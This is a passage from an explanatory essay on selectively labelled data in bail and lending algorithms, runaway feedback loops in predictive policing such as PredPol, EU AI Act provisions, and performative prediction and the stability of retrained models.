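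Another objection is that failure to appear may be the wrong outcome to measure. A judge who detains someone likely to attend court may be trying to prevent a violent crime, and one who releases someone likely to miss court may be considering that person's children. An algorithm can look better than such a judge simply because the evaluation counts only the outcome the algorithm predicts. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted-payoff bias. They reply that New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, and that the simulated policy reduced every category of crime they examined, including violent crime. The policy could also reduce racial disparities in jailing at the same time.

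That reply covers the goals the researchers could measure, but not a judge's concern for a defendant's family or job. But some of the disagreement does seem to come from poor prediction. Rambachan estimates in a later paper, which Courthouse News reported on in *can algorithms help judges make decisions*, that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics.

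A court that adopts an algorithm will probably show its score to a judge, who may ignore it. Judges could do better than the algorithm alone if they overrule the score only when they know something important, but they could lose most of the algorithm's benefit if they overrule it on poor hunches. Past decisions made without the score cannot show which would happen. A court could find out by showing judges the score in randomly chosen cases and comparing the results with those of the other cases.

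### Assignment as an instrument

Contraction takes its outcomes from the most lenient judges alone. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, set out a general form that uses everyone's records. They treat the assignment of cases as an instrumental variable, meaning something that shifts a decision but has no other connection with the outcome. In the bail example this requires three things:

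- Judges release defendants with the same record at different rates.
- Among defendants with the same record, the assignment has no connection with hidden features or with how a defendant would behave if released.
- The judge influences the recorded outcome only through the decision to release or detain.

Chen and colleagues regard the last condition as automatically satisfied, because the recorded outcome depends only on the release decision and the defendant's true outcome. But judges can do more than release or detain. If one judge orders supervision and another does not, the same defendant might appear in court under the first and abscond under the second.

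Even when all three conditions hold, they do not generally determine how many defendants would fail to appear if the court released everyone. To see why, take defendants with identical records. Let p(u) be the chance that someone with hidden features u would fail to appear, and let g(u) be the lenient judge's chance of releasing that person minus the strict judge's. The lenient judge's release rate is higher by E[g(u)], and the rate of recorded failures per case is higher by E[g(u)p(u)]. Dividing the second difference by the first gives

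E[g(u)p(u)] / E[g(u)] = E[p(u)] + Cov(g(u), p(u)) / E[g(u)].

The quantity of interest is E[p(u)], the failure rate under universal release. The ratio equals it exactly when the covariance is zero, which means that the gap between the judges is no larger or smaller, on average, for risky defendants than for safe ones. For any number of judges, Chen and colleagues write the ratio as

P(y = 1 | x) = Cov(a·y, z | x) / Cov(a, z | x),

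where z identifies the judge, a is 1 for a release and y is 1 for a failure to appear. They prove that a matching zero-covariance condition is both necessary and sufficient for this formula. Once an analyst knows the failure rate for every record, the error rate of any classifier that uses those records follows.

In the example, the lenient judge released 200 more defendants than the strict judge and had 27 more failures, so the formula gives a failure rate of 27/200, or 13.5 per cent. At that rate, there would be 135 failures if the court released all 1,000 defendants. Since 90 of the lenient judge's released defendants failed, the formula implies that 45 of that judge's 100 detainees would have failed too, although the records don't confirm this number.

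The covariance is zero if the record contains everything that predicts failure, or if the hidden factors that sway judges are unrelated to those that affect whether defendants appear in court. It is also zero if a lenient judge adds the same number of percentage points to everyone's chance of release. But a strict judge probably releases the safest defendants, so a lenient judge can raise their chances only a little. The extra releases would then come mostly from people of medium risk. Chen and colleagues think the condition will often fail.

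### Bounds for the unseen outcomes

Without the zero-covariance condition, the analyst can still compute a worst-case range like the one for the loan officer's applicants. The lower limit counts only a judge's recorded failures, and the upper limit also counts every detainee as a failure. Because random assignment gave the judges similar defendants, the true rate must lie within every judge's range, and therefore between the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. The table adds a third judge, whose decisions are more erratic.

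| Judge, 1,000 cases each | Released | Recorded failures | Detained | Possible failure rate if all went free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 700 | 63 | 300 | 6.3–36.3% |
| Lenient | 900 | 90 | 100 | 9–19% |
| Erratic | 850 | 120 | 150 | 12–27% |

The strict and lenient judges together give a range of 9 to 19 per cent, the same as the lenient judge alone. Adding the erratic judge narrows it to 12 to 19 per cent, because he released people whom the lenient judge would have detained and who then failed to appear. Poor decisions can therefore provide information about outcomes that good decisions would leave unobserved. They can also make the exact formula fail. For the lenient and erratic judges, it gives 30 extra failures for 50 fewer releases, or a rate of minus 60 per cent.

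Unlike the worst-case range, some other methods assume that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would. The erratic judge violates this assumption too, and Rambachan and colleagues consider it especially unlikely to hold when the instrument is the random assignment of decision-makers.

If two judges' ranges do not overlap, and sampling error is not the cause, either the assignment was not random or the judges affected the outcomes in some other way. Overlapping ranges do not prove that the assignment was random or that the judges had no other effect on the outcomes.

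Chen and colleagues prove that their bounds are tight, meaning that every value in the range is compatible with the data and the assumptions. Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If no defendant had more than a 50 per cent chance of failing, whatever their hidden features, the lenient judge's 100 detainees could add at most 50 expected failures, and the upper limit would fall from 19 to 14 per cent. An older approach, which Chen and colleagues attribute to De-Arteaga and others, assigns the bad outcome to cases that decision-makers consistently reject. If all 100 detainees were such cases, this approach would put the failure rate at 19 per cent, the top of the original range.

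To train a classifier, Chen and colleagues calculate a range for the probability that a defendant with each kind of record will fail to appear, then minimise the worst-case error relative to the best possible classifier. The classifier predicts that a defendant will appear if the whole range is below 50 per cent, and will fail to appear if the whole range is above it. It also predicts failure for a range of 40 to 70 per cent, because more of the range is above 50 per cent, but such cases get little weight in training.

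They tested this on 10,459 home loan applications with known repayment outcomes. They invented ten loan officers, assigned applications to them at random and hid the outcomes of the loans the officers declined. The officers' decisions depended partly on a hidden variable related to repayment. Reweighting the visible outcomes by recorded features did about as well as ignoring the selection bias, as expected when the reasons for selection are hidden. The methods that used the officers' identities did better, and their advantage grew with the influence of the hidden variable. Training on the bounds beat training on the exact formula even in simulations where the formula was valid, perhaps because the formula divides by an estimated quantity that can be close to zero. Real loan officers may differ less from one another than the invented ones did, which would make the bounds wider.

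### Other assumptions about the unseen cases

Many lenders have no random assignment to use. Rambachan and colleagues therefore build a framework around the quantity that every method has to supply in some way: the difference δ(x) between the failure rates of unselected and selected people with the same record. The overall rate for that record is

P(y = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | a = 1, x) + P(a = 0 | x) · δ(x).

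The analyst sets limits on δ(x) and calculates the range of results they imply. The limits may come from a substitute outcome, such as whether a declined applicant defaulted on another lender's loan, or from an instrument. For the strict judge, the overall failure rate is 9 per cent plus 0.3 times δ. The lenient judge's records show that the overall rate is between 9 and 19 per cent, so δ is between 0 and about 33 points. The strict judge's 300 detainees would therefore have failed at a rate of 9 to 42 per cent, whereas that judge's own records were consistent with any rate from 0 to 100 per cent.

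Some measures of a model's performance, such as the share of failures it catches, are harder to bound than its error rate. The algorithm acting alone would detain 56 of the lenient judge's 90 known failures, or 62 per cent. But the judge's 100 detainees may include further failures, which could change both the number the algorithm catches and the total. If the 60 it would detain would all have appeared and the 40 it would release would all have failed to appear, it catches 56 of 130, or 43 per cent. In the opposite case, it catches 116 of 150, or 77 per cent. Rambachan and colleagues show how to calculate such limits when the unseen outcomes also depend on the record.

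They applied the framework to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. Changing the assumptions about hidden reasons substantially changed which applicants counted as low or high risk. An analysis that ignored hidden reasons suggested that an existing credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated how strong the hidden selection would have to be for that disparity to vanish across all applications. A lender can judge whether selection that strong is plausible more easily than it can estimate its exact strength. The analysis is complicated by the fact that a loan requires both an offer from the bank and acceptance by the applicant, and applicants who decline may have reasons that no bank employee knows.

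### Measuring discrimination in selected data

Missing outcomes also complicate the question of whether judges treat racial groups differently. A gap in release rates could reflect different rates of misconduct, and a comparison of released defendants alone inherits the judges' selection. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, instead compare the treatment of white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. Within one group,

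P(released | would offend) = recorded offenders per case / P(would offend).

The numerator, the number of defendants who offended after release, comes from the court's records. If 84 of a group's 1,000 defendants offended after release and 160 would have done so had everyone been released, judges released 52.5 per cent of the would-be offenders. A similar calculation gives the release rate for those who would not offend.

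The only missing number is the 160, which Arnold and colleagues estimate for each race from the differences between judges. They measure how misconduct among released defendants changes with judges' release rates, then extrapolate to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. In the running example, 9 per cent of the strict judge's released defendants failed to appear, compared with 10 per cent of the lenient judge's. A straight line through those two points reaches 10.5 per cent at full release, whereas the exact formula gave 13.5 per cent from the same judges. Both figures fall within the worst-case range of 9 to 19 per cent, so choosing between them depends on assumptions about people whom neither judge released. The extrapolation is safer if some judges release nearly everyone.

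Using this method, Arnold and colleagues attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to unequal treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct. They did further modelling and found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which judges use race as a guide to risk.

A predictive algorithm can produce the same inequality without using race. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) shows that this happens when the algorithm's inputs differ systematically by race among people with the same potential outcomes. For example, if police arrest members of one group more readily, two people who are equally likely to offend may have different numbers of past arrests. The paper uses the random assignment of judges to estimate these differences, then removes them from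 the inputs. In the New York data, the resulting algorithms eliminated the measured discrimination. They also predicted misconduct more accurately, because they corrected for the outcomes that detention had hidden. Rambachan and colleagues note that this approach covers only algorithms whose predictions are linear in their inputs, which excludes the tree-based model in the bail study.

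## Runaway feedback in predictive policing

Bail courts see only people the police have arrested, and arrests depend partly on where officers patrol. Some departments have used software to help decide where to patrol. The Markup (2021), an American news organisation, describes PredPol as reportedly one of the most widely used such products. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed and released it in 2011. It uses the type, place and time of past incidents to forecast crime in squares of 500 by 500 feet, and recommends that officers patrol the squares with the highest forecasts.

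Incidents enter police records when residents report them or officers discover them on patrol. Officers can discover crimes only where they are, so crimes elsewhere are censored outcomes unless someone reports them. If the software learns from discovered incidents, its forecasts help determine its future training data.

The result can be runaway feedback, in which police patrol where the model forecasts crime, and the incidents they discover push later forecasts further from the true crime rates. This differs from bias inherited from old records. Suppose two areas have equal amounts of crime, but past patrols favoured one, which supplied 60 of the last 100 recorded incidents. A model that continues to place 60 per cent of crime there has inherited a bias. If the patrols it recommends then raise the figure to 70 per cent and later to 80, this is runaway feedback. Correcting the old records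 would remove the inherited bias but might not prevent runaway feedback, which can begin from accurate records.

### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, looked for both effects in Oakland, California. PredPol's developers had published their algorithm, so the researchers could run it themselves. It adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. The forecast rate of crime in area n at time t is

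λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum covers the times tᵢ of all earlier incidents on record in that area. The term μₙ is a steady background rate. Each recorded incident raises the forecast by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. The formula takes no account of whether a resident or an officer brought the incident to light, or of how long officers spent in the area.

Lum and Isaac compared police records with estimates of drug use in Oakland, which they made by combining a synthetic population of the city with a national health survey. The estimated rates of drug use were fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in two clusters of neighbourhoods with largely non-white, low-income populations, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them. When they ran the algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011, it targeted Black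 residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. The forecasts in this run had no effect on what the police recorded, so the disparity came entirely from the old data.

The researchers then simulated feedback by increasing the number of recorded crimes by 20 per cent wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and giving the enlarged records to the algorithm on later days. The predicted crime rate in targeted squares, relative to the rest of the city, rose above its level in the original run. The 20 per cent was an assumption, so the simulation shows how the algorithm responds if extra patrols discover extra crime, but not how much more crime Oakland's officers would have discovered.

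### An urn with two colours

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed the loop mathematically. They imagined a single officer who visits area A or area B each day, and an urn whose coloured balls stand for the incidents on record. Each day has three steps:

1. The department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area of that colour and puts the ball back.
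2. The officer discovers an incident there with probability λ_A or λ_B, the true crime rate of the area.
3. If the officer discovers an incident, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

The aim is for each area's share of the patrols to match its share of the crime. With n_A and n_B balls in the urn, the probability that the next new ball belongs to area A is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

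If the two crime rates are equal, they cancel, leaving n_A / (n_A + n_B), which is area A's current share of the balls. An area with 60 of 100 balls therefore has a 60 per cent chance of supplying the next one. Its share may rise or fall by luck, but the expected share stays at 60 per cent. As the urn fills, each new ball changes the share less, and the share stabilises.

The final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely. If it starts with 60 and 40, the first area usually ends up with 50 to 70 per cent of the patrols, although the correct figure is 50. Further patrolling never corrects the records, but on average it doesn't worsen them either, so in this case the feedback mainly preserves an inherited bias.

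Unequal crime rates produce a different result. Suppose an officer has a 10 per cent chance of discovering an incident on a visit to area A and an 11 per cent chance in area B. If patrols start out evenly divided, B supplies 11 of every 21 discoveries, or 52.4 per cent, which is its correct share. But B then receives more than half of the visits, so its share of discoveries rises above 52.4 per cent. In general, if B has a share s of the balls, its expected share of new balls is

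0.11s / (0.11s + 0.10(1 − s)),

which is larger than s whenever the urn contains both colours. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B receives all the patrols, whatever the starting numbers.

That long-run outcome may never occur in practice. If each area starts with 100 balls, on the average path officers would have to discover more than three trillion incidents before B received 90 per cent of the patrols. A large stock of old records slows the process, which can be much faster in software that learns only from recent incidents. Ensign and colleagues modelled such software by giving every ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after each round. The theorem is better evidence of the direction of the error than of its size after a year or two.

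They ran this version on Lum and Isaac's data. The two Oakland areas with the most incidents on record had 609 and 379, and a randomly chosen area had 7. The estimated drug-use incidents per day were much closer, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36. The top area should therefore receive 56.7 per cent of patrols when paired with the second, and 61.0 per cent when paired with the random area. When only discovered incidents updated the urn, the simulations converged on sending every patrol to the top area in both pairings.

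The pairing with the random area also had a large inherited bias. Before any feedback, nearly 99 per cent of the incidents in the pair's starting records were from the top area.

### Adding residents' reports

Residents can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose the department gives discovered incidents a weight w and reported incidents a weight 1 − w, and that both occur in proportion to true crime. The top area adds its reports every day, but its discoveries only on the share s of days when the officer goes there. In the long run,

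s / (1 − s) = (λ₁ / λ₂) · (1 − w + ws) / (1 − ws),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the crime rates of the top area and the other area. This is a rearrangement of the quadratic equation that Ensign and colleagues solve. If w is 0, the last factor is 1 and patrols match crime. If w is 1, the last factor becomes s / (1 − s) and cancels with the left side, so no lasting division of patrols is possible unless the crime rates are equal. The table gives the share of patrols that the higher-crime area would receive at different weights.

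| Areas compared | Correct share | Equal weights | 90% weight on discoveries | Discoveries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland: top and second | 56.7% | 59.9% | 77.6% | 100% |
| Oakland: top and random | 61.0% | 65.9% | 85.5% | 100% |
| Crime rates of 11% and 10% | 52.4% | 53.6% | 62.4% | 100% |

With equal weights, the top Oakland area receives about three percentage points too many patrols when paired with the second. Reports do not remove the error completely, as Ensign and colleagues emphasise, but a three-point error is a far smaller problem than one area losing all its patrols. The practical danger therefore depends heavily on how much of a system's data comes from officers' own discoveries.

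The urn model is also simpler than the real software. Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's algorithm over a year, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. When it used only incidents that police discovered, its forecasts varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the correct shares. They thought the algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback when the data included many reported incidents.

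### Discarding some discoveries

Ensign and colleagues correct the urn model by adding a step. After the officer discovers an incident, the department draws a second ball and records the incident only if the two balls differ in colour. The department therefore discards 90 per cent of discoveries from an area that receives 90 per cent of patrols.

Suppose two areas have the same 10 per cent crime rate, but over 1,000 days the officer makes 900 visits to A and 100 to B. The officer discovers about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The department keeps one tenth of the incidents from A and nine tenths of those from B, which leaves about nine from each area. Each day adds an A ball with probability s(1 − s)λ_A and a B ball with probability (1 − s)sλ_B, where s is A's share of the patrols and λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates. The factor s(1 − s) cancels in the ratio of these probabilities, so the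 expected ratio of new A records to new B records depends only on the crime rates.

The same filter works on PredPol without any change to the software. The department keeps a discovered incident with a probability equal to the other area's share of the forecast. It does not filter residents' reports, since they do not depend on patrols. In the simulations, the repaired urns converged on the correct shares, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated noisily around them. The method is a variant of inverse-propensity weighting, which gives less weight to records that the decision-maker was more likely to collect.

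With this repair, the department in the example throws away 82 of its 100 discoveries. The repair also requires every area to have a known, non-zero chance of a patrol. In the simulations, a random draw decides where the officer goes. But a department that always patrols the 20 squares with the highest forecasts has no discoveries from the other squares to keep. This is again a failure of overlap, and the department would need to send some patrols to those other squares at random.

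A more serious assumption is that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers search twice as many people per visit in A as in B, they may discover twice as many offences in A even though the true rates are equal. The filter corrects for the number of visits but not for what officers do on them, so A would end up with two thirds of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work if recorded incidents do not track true crime. They also leave open the technical difficulties that arise when there are many areas and each has only a small chance of being patrolled.

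### The dispute over drug crime

Critics of the Oakland simulation pointed out that PredPol's maker had said departments should not use the software for drug crime. Lum responded in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. She wrote that she and Isaac had chosen drug crime because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police, and that their argument applied to any model trained on police records without correction and was not meant to single out PredPol. She added that a forecasting competition run by the US National Institute of Justice had asked entrants to predict drug crime.

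Another objection was that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum answered that the Oakland data contained both arrests and reports that had not led to one, and that reports are probably biased too. This is a fair reply about inherited bias but a weaker defence of the runaway argument, because burglaries usually enter the records when victims call the police, while drug offences often enter them when an officer sees the offence. In the urn model, a system limited to burglary therefore has a small w and a correspondingly small error.

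Some departments did use the software for drug crime. The Markup found nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences in Piscataway, New Jersey. The chief executive replied that the company advised agencies not to include crimes that have no clear victim and depend on officers' discretion, but that agencies made their own decisions. The Oakland simulation was therefore relevant to some real deployments, though not to the use the company recommended.

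### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examines arrests during a randomised trial in three Los Angeles Police Department divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. The Markup describes the research as the work of PredPol's founders. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target squares, without knowing whether an algorithm or a police analyst had selected them. The maps were assigned at random, and officers received the algorithm's on 249 test days and the analyst's on 261.

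The proportions of arrested people who were Black, Latino and white were similar on days when the algorithm chose the target squares and days when it did not. On algorithm days, total arrests were unchanged in two divisions and slightly lower in the third. Arrests inside the target squares roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, but those squares also had more crime. In Foothill, arrests per crime fell from 14.9 to 8.5 per cent, while in the other two divisions they were about the same.

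The trial compared an algorithm with human analysts, so it could not show whether the analysts' patrols were biased. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this and say they had no data on stops and searches that did not end in an arrest. They conclude that the algorithm did not make the racial pattern of arrests worse than it was under existing practice.

It was also a poor test for runaway feedback. The algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, mostly from victims' reports, so arrests did not feed back into it in the way the Oakland simulation assumed. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated within each division, so incidents recorded on an algorithm day probably also informed the analysts' later maps, and a loop could have affected both sides of the comparison. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or crimes that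 depend on officers' discretion.

The trial suggests that patrols can reduce crime, an effect missing from Ensign and colleagues' urn model, which treats crime rates as fixed. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4 per cent with the algorithm's maps and 3.5 per cent with the analysts', although the difference was too uncertain to establish that the algorithm did better. If patrols prevent burglaries, victims in the patrolled area have fewer to report, and the next forecast for that area falls. Patrols would then move elsewhere, which would counteract runaway feedback.

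### Predictions in use

In a 2021 investigation, The Markup analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American police agencies, covering February 2018 to January 2021. The predictions came from files that the company had left unprotected online. In at least 84 per cent of the jurisdictions, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. Arrests per resident were also higher in the most-targeted neighbourhoods at all 11 departments that supplied detailed arrest records.

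This pattern is consistent with inherited bias, a real difference in crime, or both, but it does not show whether the predictions changed the records. An arrest-based feedback loop would require predictions to lead to more arrests. In the same 11 departments, however, arrest rates in targeted places were about the same on days with and without a prediction.

Biased predictions can influence patrols only if officers act on them, and officers may have ignored many. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed responses to less than 2 per cent of predictions, though the department may not have logged every response. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers spent under a minute at the majority of predicted locations.

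Runaway feedback in predictive policing is well established in theory and simulation, but neither the Los Angeles trial nor The Markup's investigation found a complete loop in the field. To find one, researchers would need to know where officers went because of each forecast, which incidents they discovered there, and whether those incidents raised the next forecast. Nearly every agency refused The Markup's requests for the patrol data, so the lack of an observed loop is weak evidence that none existed.

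### Uneven reports from residents

PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that some areas received more predictions because their residents reported more crime. But residents' reports are an imperfect measure of crime too. Lum and Isaac note that people's willingness to report varies with their trust in the police and with how much policing they want.

Suppose two areas each have 100 burglaries, and residents report 80 in one and 40 in the other. A model trained on the reports will place two thirds of the burglaries in the first area. Ensign and colleagues' filter will not change this, because it does not adjust reports. The error need not grow over time, but it will last as long as the difference in reporting.

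In *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated predictive policing in Bogotá, Colombia, using surveys of crime victims in the city's districts. Predicted hot spots shifted from districts with high crime and low reporting to districts where victims reported more, some of which had only moderate crime. Police following these predictions would patrol some areas too much and others too little.

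Uneven reporting also bears on a decision by PredPol. The Markup describes a 2018 study, led by one of the company's founders, which found that the software would have subjected Latino residents of Indianapolis to two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. The researchers found a way to reduce the disparity that made the predictions somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt it, saying it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. That defence is reasonable if crime reports reflect victimisation. If they partly reflect people's willingness to call the police, some of the lost accuracy is only a poorer match with biased records.

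### Current use and European law

Many of the agencies that The Markup approached had already stopped using PredPol, which was renamed Geolitica in 2021. Predictive policing continues in other forms. In September 2026 Techdirt, citing an investigation by 404 Media, reported that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If the units learn from what those stops uncover, their labels will be selective, because police do not search the drivers whom the analysis did not flag.

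Several EU member states have adopted predictive policing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Article 5 of the Act bans systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It does not ban systems that support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Forecasts about places also fall outside the ban unless the system uses location data to profile a person, according to the European Commission's guidelines as reported by the law firm Freshfields. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action to enforce Article 5.

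The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page directly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they enter use. Developers must remove or minimise the risk that possibly biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. The wording fits a PredPol-style system that retrains daily on new incidents. It is less clear whether it covers a model that stays fixed until its developer releases a new version, although a loop can also run through successive versions.

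It is also uncertain whether a system that forecasts only where crime will occur counts as high-risk. The category that the Future of Privacy Forum cites for permitted crime prediction concerns assessments of people. If place-based systems are not high-risk, Article 15 would not apply to the kind of software in which researchers have studied runaway feedback most closely.

The duty is not yet in force for law enforcement. High-risk systems in that field were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation postponed the date to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the same date and attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, which would give developers a recognised way to show that they comply. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality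 management, had appeared.

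## Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

Predictions can change the outcomes they predict. If police patrol where a forecast predicts crime, they may prevent some of it. If an analyst forecasts that a share price will rise, traders may buy the share and push the price up. If a navigation service reports that a road is clear, drivers may fill it.

A response function R describes this influence by giving the outcome R(p) that follows a published prediction p, or the average outcome if chance plays a part. For a weather forecast, R(p) is the same whatever p is. A prediction is self-fulfilling if a higher p leads to a higher outcome, as with the share price, and self-defeating if it leads to a lower one, as when a forecast of long delays keeps drivers away. Self-defeating predictions can be useful. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students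 are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them.

A self-fulfilling prediction in this sense may still be wrong. If a forecast of 100 raises a price from 60 to 80, it has moved the price toward the forecast but is still 20 too high. A public prediction p is correct only at a fixed point, where the resulting outcome R(p) equals p.

### Whether a public forecast can be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, recounts his reasoning that any forecast published with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and invalidated the forecast. Suppose an institute forecasts growth of 2 per cent, firms invest more because of the forecast, and growth reaches 3 per cent. Had the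 institute forecast 3 per cent, firms would have responded to that figure too, and growth might have been 3.4 per cent.

In reply, Grunberg and Modigliani argued in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a forecaster who allows for people's response to a forecast can, in principle, pick a number that will still be right after publication. Herbert Simon made the same argument that year in a study of how forecasts affect elections. In the growth example, if each extra point in the forecast adds 0.4 points to growth, a published forecast of about 3.7 per cent comes true.

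Let R(p) be the outcome when the forecast is p, where both lie between 0 and 1, like a candidate's share of the vote. The gap R(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0, because no outcome is below 0, and it cannot be positive at p = 1, because no outcome is above 1. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the gap must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for several outcomes at once.

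The argument fails if the outcome does not vary continuously with the forecast. Suppose a candidate's supporters stay at home if a poll forecasts 50 per cent or more for her, and she then gets 40 per cent. If the forecast is any lower, they turn out and she gets 60 per cent, so no published forecast can be correct. Real vote counts also change in jumps, but if each jump is a single vote, some forecast will be wrong by at most about one vote.

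Even when the response R is continuous, a forecaster has to know R to find a fixed point, and there may be several. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each be correct if published. The newspaper could therefore honestly publish 10 per cent, and the bank would probably be safe, or 90 per cent, and it would probably be ruined.

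Later work qualified the 1954 result. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves, by contrast, that accurate predictions can always be computed efficiently, no matter how they influence the data. This must be a looser kind of accuracy than one announced number matching the result it causes, since no number does so in the poll example.

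### Stable and optimal models

A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person and is rarely right about everyone. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), from which the survey takes its main title, extended the idea of a fixed point to such models. It replaced the response function with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when a model with parameters θ (the numbers set during training) is in use. For a lender, D(θ) would reflect both the defaults that higher interest rates cause and the changes that applicants make to improve their scores.

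The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can change when the model changes:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. If ε is 0, the model does not influence the data.

Let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of model θ on data from D. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of model:

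- A performatively stable model θ_PS has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) of all models θ. It is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model.
- A performatively optimal model θ_PO has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)). Each candidate θ is here judged on the data that it would itself produce.

A developer can check stability by deploying the model, collecting data and retraining, but checking optimality requires knowing what data every other model would have produced.

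Retraining alone can lead to a stable model. Suppose a model predicts a single number p, and the average outcome is then 10 + 0.5p. Each round of retraining sets the next prediction to the latest average. Starting from 0, the next predictions are 10, 15 and 17.5, and the distance to the stable prediction, 20, halves each round. The table compares this relationship between prediction and outcome with three others.

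| Average outcome | Successive predictions | Fixed point | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.5p | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | 20 | Approaches 20 from below |
| 10 + 1.5p | 0, 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | −20 | Grows without limit |
| 30 − 0.5p | 0, 30, 15, 22.5, 18.75 | 20 | Overshoots, but approaches 20 |
| 40 − p | 10, 30, 10, 30, 10 | 20 | Alternates for ever |

The response 40 − p could describe travel time on a road, in minutes, where p is the forecast. A forecast of 10 minutes attracts so many drivers that the journey takes 30, and a forecast of 30 keeps so many away that it takes 10. A forecast of 20 would be correct, but full retraining never reaches it. If the service moved only halfway towards the latest result, it would go from 10 to 20 and stay there. Halfway steps would not help with the response 10 + 1.5p, because each step would still move the forecast further from the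 fixed point.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for retraining to converge. It uses two properties of the loss. The loss must be strongly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a curvature of at least γ. It must also be smooth, so that moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most β. If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and after k rounds

‖θ_k − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^k ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖.

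To see why, take two models a distance d apart and retrain each on the data it produces. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most βεd. If the loss has curvature γ, a change in slope of that size moves its minimum by at most βεd/γ. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, each round brings any two models closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. For squared error on a single number, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. Of the four responses in the table, the two with slopes of 0.5 and −0.5 meet it.

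Retraining is guaranteed to converge only if every assumption holds. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss, which has no curvature, and predictions limited to between −1 and 1. From any start other than the stable point at 0, retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

### Learning and steering

A stable model need not have the lowest error. Suppose a lender's forecast p of default determines the interest rate, and the borrower then defaults with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. This assumed effect is far stronger than the credit experiments suggest, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The stable forecast is 0.6, because it produces a default probability of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Its expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A forecast of 1 produces a default probability of 0.8. It is wrong only for the 20 per cent who repay, so its expected squared error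 is 0.20.

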